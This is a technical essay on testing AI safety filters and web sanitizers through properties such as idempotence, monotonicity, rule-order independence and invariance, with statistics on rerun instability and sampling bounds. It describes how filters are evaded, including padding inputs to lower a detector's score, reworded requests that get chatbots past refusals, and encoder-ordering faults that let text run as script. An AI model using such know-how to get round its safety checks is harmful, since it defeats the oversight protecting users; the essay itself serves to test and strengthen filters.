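# Algebraic properties as testable specifications for AI safety filters

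## Safety filters as functions and the properties they can be tested for

A safety filter is software that screens or changes the text going into or out of an AI system. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (systems in which a language model acts through other software) often run with several. However it works internally, a filter is a function that takes in text and returns either a decision or new text. Functions can have algebraic properties, which are laws such as that adding two numbers in either order gives the same sum, or that rounding an already rounded number doesn't change it. Some of these properties are reasonable requirements for a safety filter. Redacting an already redacted letter should change nothing, and adding a recipe after a threat should not make the threat acceptable. A tester can check either requirement without first deciding which texts are harmful, which is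 the main reason these properties are of practical interest.

### The kinds of filter and where they sit

A classifier returns a harm score, which a threshold turns into a decision. The model in OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation is typical. It takes text or an image and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and an overall flag. For one frame of a war film, it returned 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flagged only violence.

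A guard model is a language model used as a classifier, and it often takes a written list of rules as input along with the content. A developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard, described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), supplies both a policy and the text to judge under it. A gaming forum, for example, might write a policy about posts that discuss cheating. An ordinary classifier takes only the content as input, and its developers fix the policy in advance through the examples they train it on.

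A rewriter returns changed text. Privacy Filter, a small model from OpenAI, replaces names, phone numbers, passwords and other personal data with placeholders such as [PRIVATE_EMAIL]. Other rewriters change harmful passages. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, built one that replaces a chatbot answer the classifier has flagged with a newly generated safe answer.

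Developers put filters before the model, after it, or around a tool call, which is a request from the model to run other software, such as a function that cancels an order. The placement determines what a filter can stop. As Hu and colleagues point out, a check on the final response comes too late to stop a tool that has already run. Filters at the tool can act in time, and some of them are rewriters. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls on agents, lists Presidio, which redacts sensitive content in the data passing to and from tools. Filters can also cover less than a developer expects. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input filters run only for the first agent in a chain and output filters only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither checks a tool call made by an agent in the middle, so the developer has to attach a filter to that tool.

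### Scores, thresholds and errors

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write a score-based filter as a rule with one adjustable number. The filter computes a score S(x) for the text x and compares it with a threshold τ. If S(x) ≤ τ the text goes through, and otherwise the filter blocks it. The verdict is the outcome of that comparison, here "flag" or "pass". Take four messages with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5:

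| Message | Harmful? | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a program that has frozen? | no | 0.08 | pass |
| Which household chemicals should I never mix? | no | 0.61 | flag |
| Write a note that will scare my ex into coming back | yes | 0.44 | pass |
| How can I poison my neighbour's dog? | yes | 0.93 | flag |

The chemicals question is a false positive, a harmless text that the filter flags. The note to the ex is a false negative, a harmful text that the filter passes. The false positive rate is the probability of a flag given that the text is harmless, and the false negative rate is the probability of a pass given that the text is harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the note but still block the chemicals question. Raising it to 0.7 would let the question through but still miss the note. No threshold classifies all four messages correctly, because the harmless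 question scores higher than the harmful note.

### Testing without labels

An evaluator can count either kind of error only if somebody has filled in the "Harmful?" column. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how the company's moderation model performs on labelled test data, where a score summarizing precision and recall across all thresholds ranges from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. Such labels are slow to make. For a benchmark of 1,250 conversations, Hu and colleagues had two annotators label 571 independently and two more reviewers settle the disagreements before one annotator labelled the rest under the refined guidance.

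The labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of 1,420 apparent failures of a guard model, in which its developers judged that 77% of the apparent false negatives were harmless texts with a wrong label. The developers were applying their own written rules to their own model, so the figure may be biased in its favour, but there is other evidence of noisy labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models acting as annotators disagreed on 10 to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A developer who has just written a new policy for a guard model may have no labelled examples at all. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, observes that teams which needed no labelled data to build a system usually have none to test it with.

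Testing a property doesn't require the missing column, because it compares outputs with each other. Suppose the classifier in the example flags the question about household chemicals but gives "Which cleaning products are dangerous to combine?" a score of 0.38 and passes it. For a filter's purposes, the two questions mean the same thing, so the right verdict is the same for both. The tester can therefore conclude that at least one of the two outputs is wrong without knowing which.

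Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication over two or more inputs:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A metamorphic relation requires that if the inputs satisfy a relation Rᵢ (for example, one paraphrases the other), the outputs must satisfy a relation Rₒ (here, they are equal). The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a relation as a necessary condition for correctness, so a violation reveals a fault even when nobody can judge the individual outputs. The condition is not sufficient, because a filter that passes every input also satisfies it. Metamorphic relations are attractive because a tester can write one once and run it on any number of unlabelled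 inputs, including last week's traffic.

A violation indicates a fault only if the inputs are related as the test assumes. Automatic paraphrasing sometimes changes the meaning, and then two different verdicts may both be right. Cho and colleagues read 937 violations from general language tasks and found that only about 60% were true faults. This problem mostly goes away when a program can guarantee how the inputs are related, for example when it puts the same rules in a different order.

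### Four properties

Below, x is a text, f and h are rewriters, s(x) is a classifier's score, v(x) is a verdict, and g(R, x) is the verdict of a guard model that reads the rules R along with x. Each formula is a claim about every possible input, so one counterexample refutes it.

Idempotence means that applying a filter twice gives the same result as applying it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

A rewriter that has replaced an email address with [PRIVATE_EMAIL] should leave the placeholder unchanged on a second pass. If the second pass changes something, either the first pass missed something or the second damaged text that was already clean. This property, called idempotence, came to filters from web security. Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues checked it in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* for the functions that make untrusted text safe to display in a browser.

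Monotonicity means that a change in one direction never moves the result in the other. Write x ⊑ x′ when x′ is x with more material of a specified kind added. Then

x ⊑ x′ ⇒ s(x) ≤ s(x′)

and, for verdicts, if v(x) is "flag" then v(x′) is "flag" too. The question about poisoning a dog should not drop from 0.93 to 0.47 because the sender appends a paragraph about the weather. For a guard model the addition can also go into the rules: if R′ is R plus one more prohibition, then any text that g flags under R it should flag under R′.

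The kind of addition must be specified because some additions may properly change the verdict, such as a sentence explaining that the threat above comes from a court record. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which additions cannot excuse anything. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, decide this one feature at a time. In their detector for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, the suspicion score must rise or stay the same as a page runs more background workers. For a detector of Twitter spam, they suggest that more followers should lower the score, because followers are expensive to buy.

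Order-independence means that rearranging the parts does not change the result. For a guard model with rules r₁ to rₙ and any reordering σ of them,

g(r₁, …, rₙ; x) = g(rσ(1), …, rσ(n); x)

so a policy that lists weapons before self-harm should give the same verdicts as one that lists self-harm before weapons. Two rewriters commute if f(h(x)) = h(f(x)). Suppose f replaces email addresses with [EMAIL] and h deletes anything in square brackets. With f first the placeholder disappears, and with h first it survives, so these two do not commute. That is no fault in itself if the team has chosen an order and keeps to it. It becomes one when different parts of a product apply the same filters in different orders. For classifiers that all read the same text, the way their verdicts combine settles the matter: under a veto rule, where one flag is enough to block, order cannot affect the verdict, whereas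 in a cascade an earlier stage may decide what a later one reads.

A filter can have one of these properties and lack another. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied detectors of malicious Android apps that treat an app as an unordered set of features. Many of these detectors in effect add up the evidence from each feature. A sum is the same in any order, but it is not monotone. If one malicious feature counts +3 and an attacker adds two harmless-looking features at −2 each, the total falls from 3 to −1. Taking the maximum instead keeps the score at 3 or higher, whatever the attacker adds. The real system applies the same principle to long lists of numbers and also needs a monotone final stage.

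Invariance means that the verdict stays the same under a change that keeps the meaning. With x ~ x′ for "x and x′ mean the same as far as the policy is concerned",

x ~ x′ ⇒ v(x) = v(x′)

A safety filter should give the same verdict to a bomb threat x against a school in Denver and to x′, the same threat with Denver changed to San Jose. In the simplest case, x′ = x, and the same text is submitted twice. A conventional classifier passes this test trivially, but a guard model that samples its answer at random may not.

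### Which property fits which filter

The type of a filter's output settles most of this:

| Filter | Takes in | Gives back | Properties to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | text | score and verdict | monotonicity under added text; invariance |
| Guard model | rules and text | verdict | the same, plus monotonicity under added prohibitions and independence of rule order |
| Rewriter | text | text | idempotence; commuting with other rewriters |
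| Rewriter, then classifier | text | verdict on the new text | rewritten text passes |

Idempotence can be tested only if a function's output can serve as its next input. A classifier's verdict can't, because "flag" is not a message to screen, so v(v(x)) has no meaning. One could instead treat the classifier and the block together as a function that returns either the original text or nothing, as Kuamr and colleagues do. But any deterministic classifier then satisfies the formula, however bad its judgement, because a text that passed once gets the same score and passes again, and a blocked text leaves nothing to screen, so the test yields no information.

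The useful counterpart for a rewriter with a classifier behind it is

v(f(x)) = pass

Repaired text should pass the filter that flagged the original. The system that Hu and colleagues tested enforces this at run time by putting each rewrite through the same classifier again. If the classifier still flags the rewrite, the system blocks the answer without a second attempt. Every rewrite that a user sees has therefore passed, and failures of the property appear as blocked answers, which a team can count without labels. Hu and colleagues note that this guarantees consistency with the deployed filter, not safety, since a harmful rewrite that the classifier fails to flag still reaches the user.

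### Exact and approximate versions

An exact property requires two texts to match character for character, which a computer can check without judgement. Idempotence and commuting both have exact versions, which suit rewriters that make fixed substitutions. The exact version is probably too strict for a rewriter that generates new prose, because it fails if a second pass makes a harmless change such as "cannot" to "can't".

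The natural relaxation is to require equal meaning. This brings back some of the judgement the property was supposed to avoid, because something has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Terragni's group used a similarity score from another language model to decide this, and concedes that the score in effect becomes part of the test. An error in the similarity model then looks like an error in the filter.

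For classifiers the usual relaxation is equal verdicts, which ignores any movement of the score that does not cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.93 to 0.55 counts as a success and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a flip. Flips should therefore cluster near the threshold, and to some extent they do. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), the larger version of the guard model Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on 83% of paraphrases when the original score lay between 0.25 and 0.75, and on 0.25% when the model was confident that the text was safe. But it also flipped on 50% of those it had confidently scored as unsafe, and closeness to the threshold cannot explain that. (Percentages as round as 50.00 and 83.33 hint at small samples in those two bands.)

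A third relaxation limits how far the score may move. Chen and colleagues call it stability: if x and x′ differ only in a given feature, then

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ c

for some constant c. A one-sided tolerance works in the same way for monotonicity. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added phrases like "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and counted a failure only if a sentiment classifier's score became more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial model failed on 34.6% of the tweets and Microsoft's on 0.8%. These were sentiment models from 2019 and not safety filters, but the test carries over directly.

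A bound of c on the change in score guarantees an unchanged verdict only for texts that score further than c from the threshold. If c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the guarantee covers a text that scores 0.93 but not one that scores 0.55. Chen and colleagues address this with a separate property, which requires an input rated malicious with high confidence, such as 0.98, to stay classified as malicious however an attacker alters the features that are easy to change. Any such number is also specific to one version of one model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on the raw scores may need recalibration, so a tolerance of 0.1 that suits today's version may be too loose or too tight for the next.

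## Exact checks on web sanitizers

Filters that follow fixed rules need no tolerance of this kind, and for some of them a computer can prove that a property holds for every possible input. Security researchers worked out how to do this around 2010 for web sanitizers, the functions that make untrusted text safe to show on a web page. When a site shows one visitor's comment to everyone else, the comment reaches the browser in the same stream of text as the page's formatting and program code, so a comment that looks enough like code may run as code. A sanitizer is a rewriter, often only a few dozen lines long, that prevents this by removing or rewriting the characters that have a special meaning in a page.

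Short programs can be hard to get right. Hooimeijer and colleagues, who built the checking system BEK, report that in dozens of code reviews across several industries, almost every custom-written sanitizer had a security flaw, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They also mention an Internet Explorer filter that introduced working script into some pages that had none.

### Correct sanitizers in the wrong order

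*ScriptGard* (Saxena, Molnar and Livshits, 2011), written by three of BEK's five authors, had already shown that sanitizers can fail in combination even when each one is correct. It traced how text moved through a web application of over 400,000 lines of code as the application built 53 large pages. On 3,245 of the traced paths, the text went through more than one sanitizer. On 285 of these, the combination was wrong for the place where the text ended up, and on another 498, one of the sanitizers was superfluous. Some of those 498 paths applied the same encoder twice, which can break links or garble the page.

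One pair of encoders applied in the wrong order accounted for 273 of the 285 errors. One encoder makes text safe inside JavaScript, and the other makes it safe inside an HTML attribute, such as a link's address. In some places the application put a visitor's text in an HTML attribute nested inside JavaScript, so the text needed both encoders. The browser decodes the JavaScript first, so the HTML encoder must run first for its encoding to last until the browser reads the attribute. In the wrong order, the JavaScript encoder replaces a quotation mark with a numeric code, and the HTML encoder leaves that code unchanged because it contains no special HTML characters. The browser then turns the code back into a quotation mark, which can end the attribute early and make the browser read the rest of the visitor's text as part of the page.

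Both orders appeared in the application. Saxena and colleagues tried a small fraction of the faulty cases and found no working attack, partly because their tool treats text as untrusted unless it can prove otherwise. The count therefore measures coding errors and gives little indication of how many an attacker could have used.

### How BEK works

BEK is a small programming language for sanitizers that comes with an analyser. The language is deliberately limited to programs that read their input one character at a time and store only a fixed number of yes-or-no facts. One example program puts a backslash before every quotation mark that doesn't already have one. It stores only whether the previous character was a backslash that applies to the current one.

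The analyser first translates the program into a symbolic finite transducer. A finite transducer is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a character, writes zero or more characters and moves to another state. Each reachable combination of the yes-or-no facts becomes a state, so the backslash program has two. The program's cases become transitions, written

p —φ/u→ q

which means that in state p, if the next character satisfies the condition φ, the machine writes u and moves to state q. "Symbolic" refers to the conditions. An ordinary transducer needs a separate transition for each character, and Unicode has 47,057 characters that count as part of a word. A symbolic transducer covers them all with one condition.

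The analyser can then compose two transducers into a third that does the work of both in one pass. Each state of the new machine pairs one state from each original. The first machine's output becomes the second's input, and the new machine outputs only what the second writes. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, removes any transition whose condition no character can meet.

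Finally, the analyser decides whether two transducers are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. It follows both machines together while the solver searches for an input on which their outputs differ. There are infinitely many inputs but only finitely many pairs of states, so if the machines are equivalent, the search ends in time that grows at most with the square of the number of states. If they are not, BEK produces an input on which they differ. The method requires each machine to have at most one output for each input.

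BEK tests whether f is idempotent by composing f with itself and checking whether the result is equivalent to f. To test whether f and h commute, it builds one machine that applies f and then h, builds another that applies h and then f, and checks whether the two are equivalent.

### Encoding an ampersand twice

HTML marks special characters with codes that start with an ampersand. The code for "<" is `&lt;`, and because the ampersand is now special too, it has its own code, `&amp;`. An HTML encoder replaces such characters with their codes, and the browser displays the codes as the original characters. A minimal encoder needs only one state, and composing it with itself gives the last column below:

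| Next character | Output after one pass | Output after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| `&` | `&amp;` | `&amp;amp;` |
| `<` | `&lt;` | `&amp;lt;` |
| any other | unchanged | unchanged |

The HTML encoder is not idempotent. The first pass turns `&` into `&amp;`, and the second pass encodes the new ampersand again, producing `&amp;amp;`. To show this, the solver only has to find one character, such as `&`, for which one pass and two passes give different outputs. The browser decodes the text only once, so a twice-encoded heading that should read "Q&A" appears as `Q&amp;A`.

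An encoder could avoid double encoding by leaving any existing `&amp;` alone. But then an HTML tutorial writer who wants the page to show the five characters `&amp;` would get a bare ampersand. More generally, suppose an encoder f never gives two different inputs the same output, so that the original text is always recoverable. If f is also idempotent, then f(x) and x have the same output, so they must be the same text, and f changes nothing. A useful encoder that loses no information therefore cannot be idempotent, and the developer must make sure it runs exactly once. A redactor can be idempotent because it is supposed to lose information.

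### What BEK found

Hooimeijer and colleagues tested 24 programs for idempotence, and 19 passed. All 17 of the Internet Explorer 8 filters in the set were among them. These filters change parts of a page that look like injected script. Only two of the other seven programs passed, so the overall figure of 79% mostly describes one product. It is also a selected group, since the browser had 21 such filters and the team could translate only 17. The other four have to store a list of characters that may grow without limit, and BEK programs can't do that. (The results list one program outside the browser group as both idempotent and reversible. By the argument above, such a program would have to leave every text unchanged, so the entry is probably a mistake.)

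The team tested seven HTML encoders separately. Four came from internal sources, and freelance programmers wrote the other three from an English description. None was idempotent, and all failed on the ampersand. Adding the encoders to the 24 programs brings the total to 19 of 31.

Twelve of the 42 ordered pairs of different encoders (28.6%) commuted. All 12 were pairs drawn from four encoders that BEK's equivalence check showed to compute the same function, and a function always commutes with itself. No two encoders that behaved differently commuted, so the 28.6% overstates how common agreement was.

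The encoders differed only slightly. For example, one freelancer's encoder replaced hyphens with a code and another's did not. Suppose the code is `&#45;`. If the encoder that ignores hyphens runs first, a hyphen passes through it unchanged and the other encoder turns it into `&#45;`. In the other order, the hyphen first becomes `&#45;`, and the second encoder then turns the ampersand into `&amp;`, which gives `&amp;#45;`. Each encoder is defensible by itself, but an application that uses different libraries in different places may well run into this order dependence.

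Hooimeijer and colleagues used a simpler check for the Internet Explorer filters. BEK computed the set of texts that each filter changes. Of the 136 pairs of filters, only one had sets with a non-trivial overlap, and on that overlap the two filters gave identical output. They concluded that the order of the filters does not matter, provided they had extracted the filters correctly and the server did not also change the text. As they describe it, the check leaves a small gap, because even if no text triggers two filters at the start, one filter could in principle produce a text that another would then change. Comparing the two compositions of each pair would settle this.

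BEK can also determine whether any input makes a sanitizer produce a given dangerous output. The team tried this with strings from a public list of known attacks. None of the seven encoders could produce the strings meant for ordinary page text. Only one encoder ruled out all the strings meant for attributes, and each of the others ruled out 93.5% of them. The same check would work on a redactor built from fixed patterns, where it could show whether any input leads to an output that still contains a complete card number. There seems to be no published analysis like this for the redaction filters in AI products.

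BEK compared all the pairs of encoders in under a minute on a laptop of the time, but translating the seven encoders by hand had taken about three days. The translation is also the weakest step, because the proof applies only to the BEK program, and a translation mistake leaves the deployed code unproved. Developers can avoid this by writing the sanitizer in BEK and generating the JavaScript or C# from it, though they then depend on the generator being correct. In a sample of 9.6 million lines of PHP, functions that BEK could model accounted for only about 27% of the calls to string functions.

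### Proofs about the checker itself

An error in the analyser could produce a false proof. Recent work addresses this with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. In *Certified Symbolic Transducer with Applications in String Solving*, Kan (2025) gave the first formal treatment of symbolic transducers in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using about 7,500 lines of proof. Kan verified the operation that computes every output a transducer can produce from a given set of inputs, which a search for dangerous outputs needs. One example replaces a run of digits with "NUM", much as a simple redactor would. Kan did not verify the equivalence check, so a proof of idempotence would still rely on unverified code.

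Transducers now also constrain the output of language models. In grammar-constrained decoding, a checker blocks any next token (a word or piece of a word) that would make it impossible to finish the output in a required format, such as JSON. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that one such checker allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid output. The checker composes two transducers, one that turns tokens into characters and one that groups the characters into units such as numbers and brackets.

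The proof exposed a bug in the published design. The original machine used the same state for "nothing read yet" and for certain points in the middle of a unit, so it could let the model stop with a unit unfinished. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate start state. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that extra whitespace never changes the meaning, which may not hold for languages such as Python. It also guarantees only the format, so a valid JSON object can still contain instructions for making a weapon.

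*The Equational Theory of Rational String-to-String Functions* (Bojańczyk, Lewandowski and Michno, 2026) gives a complete set of axioms for the functions that finite transducers can compute when each input has exactly one output. Any true equation between such functions can be derived from the axioms step by step, including equations that express idempotence or commuting. Algorithms could already decide whether such an equation is true, and the axioms add a derivation that others can check.

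Exact checking soon becomes impossible beyond these functions. *Polyregular equivalence is undecidable in higher-order types* (Bojańczyk, Fabiański and Stefański, 2026) describes the limits. Equivalence remains decidable for deterministic transducers that can move back and forth over their input. For polyregular functions, which can also write out the whole text once for every character in it, the question was still open in April 2026. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all transducers that may give several outputs for the same input, even finite-state ones. A rewriter that samples its wording at random also has several possible outputs, so an exact check would face this difficulty even if someone could reduce the rewriter to a finite transducer.

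### Why the method does not extend to neural filters

BEK works because a sanitizer has a small exact model. The largest of the Internet Explorer filters has 25 states. A guard model is a transformer, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of learned weights, so it has no short list of cases to translate into transitions.

Computing an equivalent finite machine from a transformer's weights is impractical in general, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) show in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. They consider transformers that accept or reject a text and calculate with numbers of fixed precision, as real computers do. For some families of these transformers, the smallest equivalent finite automaton (a transducer without output) is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. If the automaton needs 2^(2ⁿ) states for a transformer of size n, then at n =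 10 the number of states has 309 digits.

Avoiding the automaton doesn't help in the worst case either. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with their size. Checking a guard model for order-independence is a question of this kind, since it compares the model under two orderings of its rules. A particular guard model might be easier to check than the worst case, but there is little research to draw on so far. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers.

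A guard model accepts only a limited length of text, so its possible inputs are finite, but there are far too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens. Exact proofs remain practical for the parts of an AI system that follow written rules, such as pattern-based redactors and the policy engines that prove properties of an agent's permissions. Testers have to check learned filters on a sample of inputs, and finding no violations does not prove that the property holds.

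## Testing learned filters by sampling

Property-based testing is one established way to check a property of software on a sample of inputs. The tester writes a generator, which draws random inputs of a chosen kind, and a property that should hold for all of them. When an input breaks the property, the testing library shrinks it by trying smaller versions and keeping those that still fail, until it finds no smaller input that fails. The developer then sees a short counterexample instead of a long random one.

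Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, illustrate the method with a function that sorts numbers. The generator draws lists of whole numbers, including the empty list and lists with repeats, and the property is that the output is in order. A function that loses half the numbers can also pass this test, so the tester needs a second property, that the output contains the same numbers as the input. In general, a property-based test samples a claim of the form

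for every x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where the precondition pre(x) picks out the valid inputs and P is the property. BEK could decide some claims of this kind for every input. A property-based test tries only as many inputs as the tester has time for.

Metamorphic testing, which Terragni traces to a 1998 technical report, starts from a source input, often an existing text. The tester transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both and checks whether the outputs stand in the required relation. This method combines easily with property-based testing. The generator supplies the source input and the transformation, and the metamorphic relation serves as the property. Metamorphic testing suits filters because monotonicity, order-independence and invariance all compare two outputs. It also works for idempotence, with the output of the first pass as the follow-up input.

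### A test for a guard model

The test below checks whether a guard model's verdict depends on the order of its rules. The function `guard(rules, text)` returns "flag" or "pass".

```
GENERATE
    text  = a random message from last week's traffic
    rules = 2 to 8 different rules from the policy
    mixed = the same rules in another random order

CHECK
    a = share of flags in 20 runs of guard(rules, text)
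    b = share of flags in 20 runs of guard(mixed, text)
    fail if a and b differ by more than 0.5

SHRINK (after a failure)
    repeat
        delete one rule from both lists, or one sentence from text
        run CHECK again
        keep the deletion if the test still fails
    until every possible deletion makes the test pass
```

Reordering a policy's rules keeps its meaning unless one rule refers to another by position ("except as rule 3 allows") or earlier rules take precedence. The generator should leave out policies with either feature. Shrinking doesn't require judging whether the text is harmful either. Deleting a sentence may make a harmful text harmless, but both runs still read the same text and should still agree. A failure that starts with eight rules and a page of text might shrink to two rules and a sentence, making it much easier for a developer to see what went wrong.

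The test takes 40 calls to the model, 20 for each order. A shorter version runs each order once and repeats only when the two verdicts differ, though it will miss some failures. Those repeats are still needed because a guard model can return different verdicts for the same input.

### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Suppose a guard model flags a certain input with probability p. Two runs disagree if the first flags and the second passes, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. For independent runs, the total is

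P(disagree) = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that two runs on an unchanged input give different results is 18% at p = 0.9 and peaks at 50% at p = 0.5. If a tester reorders the rules, runs each version once and finds flips on 18% of inputs with p = 0.9, the new order may have had no effect. The tester therefore needs to measure the flip rate between two runs on unchanged inputs, called a repeat-run baseline, before blaming any flip on the change.

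A baseline for the source input alone can still mislead. If the change moves the probability of a flag from p to q, the flip rate between the two versions is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, this is 50%, the same as the source's baseline, even though flags have become far more common. Using a baseline for each version fixes this, because the flip rate exceeds the average of the two baselines by exactly (p − q)². In the example, the baselines are 50% and 18%, which average 34%, so the excess is 16 points. Small shifts are hard to see because the difference is squared, so a move from 0.9 to 0.8 adds only one point. Comparing the shares of flags over many runs, as the pseudocode does, shows such shifts more directly.

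Developers often try to avoid the problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero, but this only reduces it. Most of the evidence comes from language models that judge other models' answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut one judge's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but another's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found flip rates between 0.13% and 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The servers probably cause these flips, for example through rounding differences when they process requests in batches, though Ayyagari did not isolate the causes. He recommends at least five reruns.

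The unstable verdicts tend to be the close ones, as the formula predicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five identical passes with a model that gives a probability for each verdict, and verdicts changed only where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. The highest rate of changed verdicts, 21.2% on an identical rerun, comes from *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), where the judge compared two models chosen because they were nearly tied. That paper says the rate for safety classification would need to be measured separately.

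Stable accuracy can't replace this measurement, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an accuracy figure. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports five runs each of a range of moderation filters, and the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points, but this doesn't show how many individual decisions changed. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice under the same instructions and changed its decision on 94 of them (8.3%). The overall scores barely moved because 39 records went from included to excluded and 55 went the other way.

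*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five guard models changed their verdicts when retrieved documents accompanied a question. The study set the temperature to zero and defined a flip as if the models were deterministic. The results for judges suggest that even at that setting, some of the flips could be variation between reruns.

### What a clean run shows

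If the true violation rate is r, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. A tester who sees no violations in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, the bound is close to 3/n:

| Tests without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations this allows per million inputs |
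|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row matters in practice because Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, tests 100 inputs by default. That is enough to find a common fault in a sorting function, but it gives little evidence about rare faults in a filter that screens millions of messages.

The bound assumes the tests are independent. Thirty variants of each of ten messages make 300 tests, but if the filter handles one variant of a message badly, it will probably handle others badly too. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tested whether two chatbots would still refuse harmful requests after changes in wording. Their 1,836 altered requests came from only 87 originals, and the 19 failures they confirmed came from 11 of the 167 pairings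 of a chatbot with an original request. A cautious tester would draw a new message for every test, or count messages instead of variants.

The bound also applies only to the distribution of inputs that the generator produces. A test that finds no violations in English forum posts gives no bound for Polish posts, or for text in a code that the sender expects the chatbot to decipher. It also doesn't limit an attacker, who can search for rare violations instead of sampling at random. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied formal verification to three classifiers that its authors had trained to detect toxic text. It represented harmful content as box-shaped regions of meaning and used a solver to look for gaps in each classifier's coverage. The solver found at least one gap in every configuration tested, and a random sample could easily have missed these gaps.

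### Follow-up inputs that change the meaning

The statistics above count every violation as a fault. The main objection to metamorphic tests of language is that a violation is not necessarily a fault when the follow-up input has lost the meaning of the source.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested how often language models break such relations on general language tasks. Their tool, LLMORPH, transforms unlabelled texts according to a chosen relation and reports the pairs of original and transformed texts whose outputs break it. They ran it on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 with 36 relations and four tasks, such as rating sentiment and answering questions about a passage. Over about 560,000 tests, the average failure rate was 18%. It ranged from almost zero for some relations to 80% for one, and from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

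About 38% of the violations that the team read were false alarms, with the share ranging from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Bad follow-up inputs were the most common cause. One transformation, meant to add a harmless misspelling, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. The similarity model that compared the outputs also caused false alarms in tasks with free-form answers, but none in a task where the tested model had to choose one of three labels. A filter's verdict is also a label, so tests of classifiers and guard models should mostly avoid this second problem.

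The datasets happened to have labels, so the team could see what each kind of test misses. In about 11% of the tests, the relation failed although the answer to the source input was correct, so checking that answer against its label would have missed the error. In about 27%, the relation held although the source answer was wrong.

Rerunning the tests does not remove the bad follow-ups. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten runs, and more than a third failed five or fewer. They conclude that inconsistency is not a major concern, which seems too optimistic. Among the failures they had read, 46% of those with a bad follow-up failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense, because a follow-up that really does differ in meaning from the original should keep getting a different answer.

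Bad follow-ups are also much more common among the failures than among all tests. Moshood and colleagues looked for requests that Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 refused in the original wording but answered after the wording was altered. Automated judges reported 312 such cases. Three researchers read them all and confirmed 19. Only 28% of the 312 apparent failures had kept their harmful intent, compared with 89% of a separate sample of 150 altered requests.

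A rough estimate from their figures suggests why. The chatbots had refused the original request in about 3,400 of the pairs. If 89% of those pairs kept the harmful intent, about 3,050 were sound tests, and 88 of these (3%) produced an apparent failure. Of the remaining 365 or so, at least 159 (more than 40%) did. A request that has lost its harmful intent should get an answer, so the chatbots behaved correctly in most of the apparent failures. Checking a random sample of follow-ups is therefore not enough, and the tester also has to read the failures.

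The other cases were ruled out mainly because the judges had mistaken a refusal or a harmless reply for compliance. Filter tests don't need such judges because they can use the filter's own decision, so the 28% is a better warning for filter testers than the 19 out of 312.

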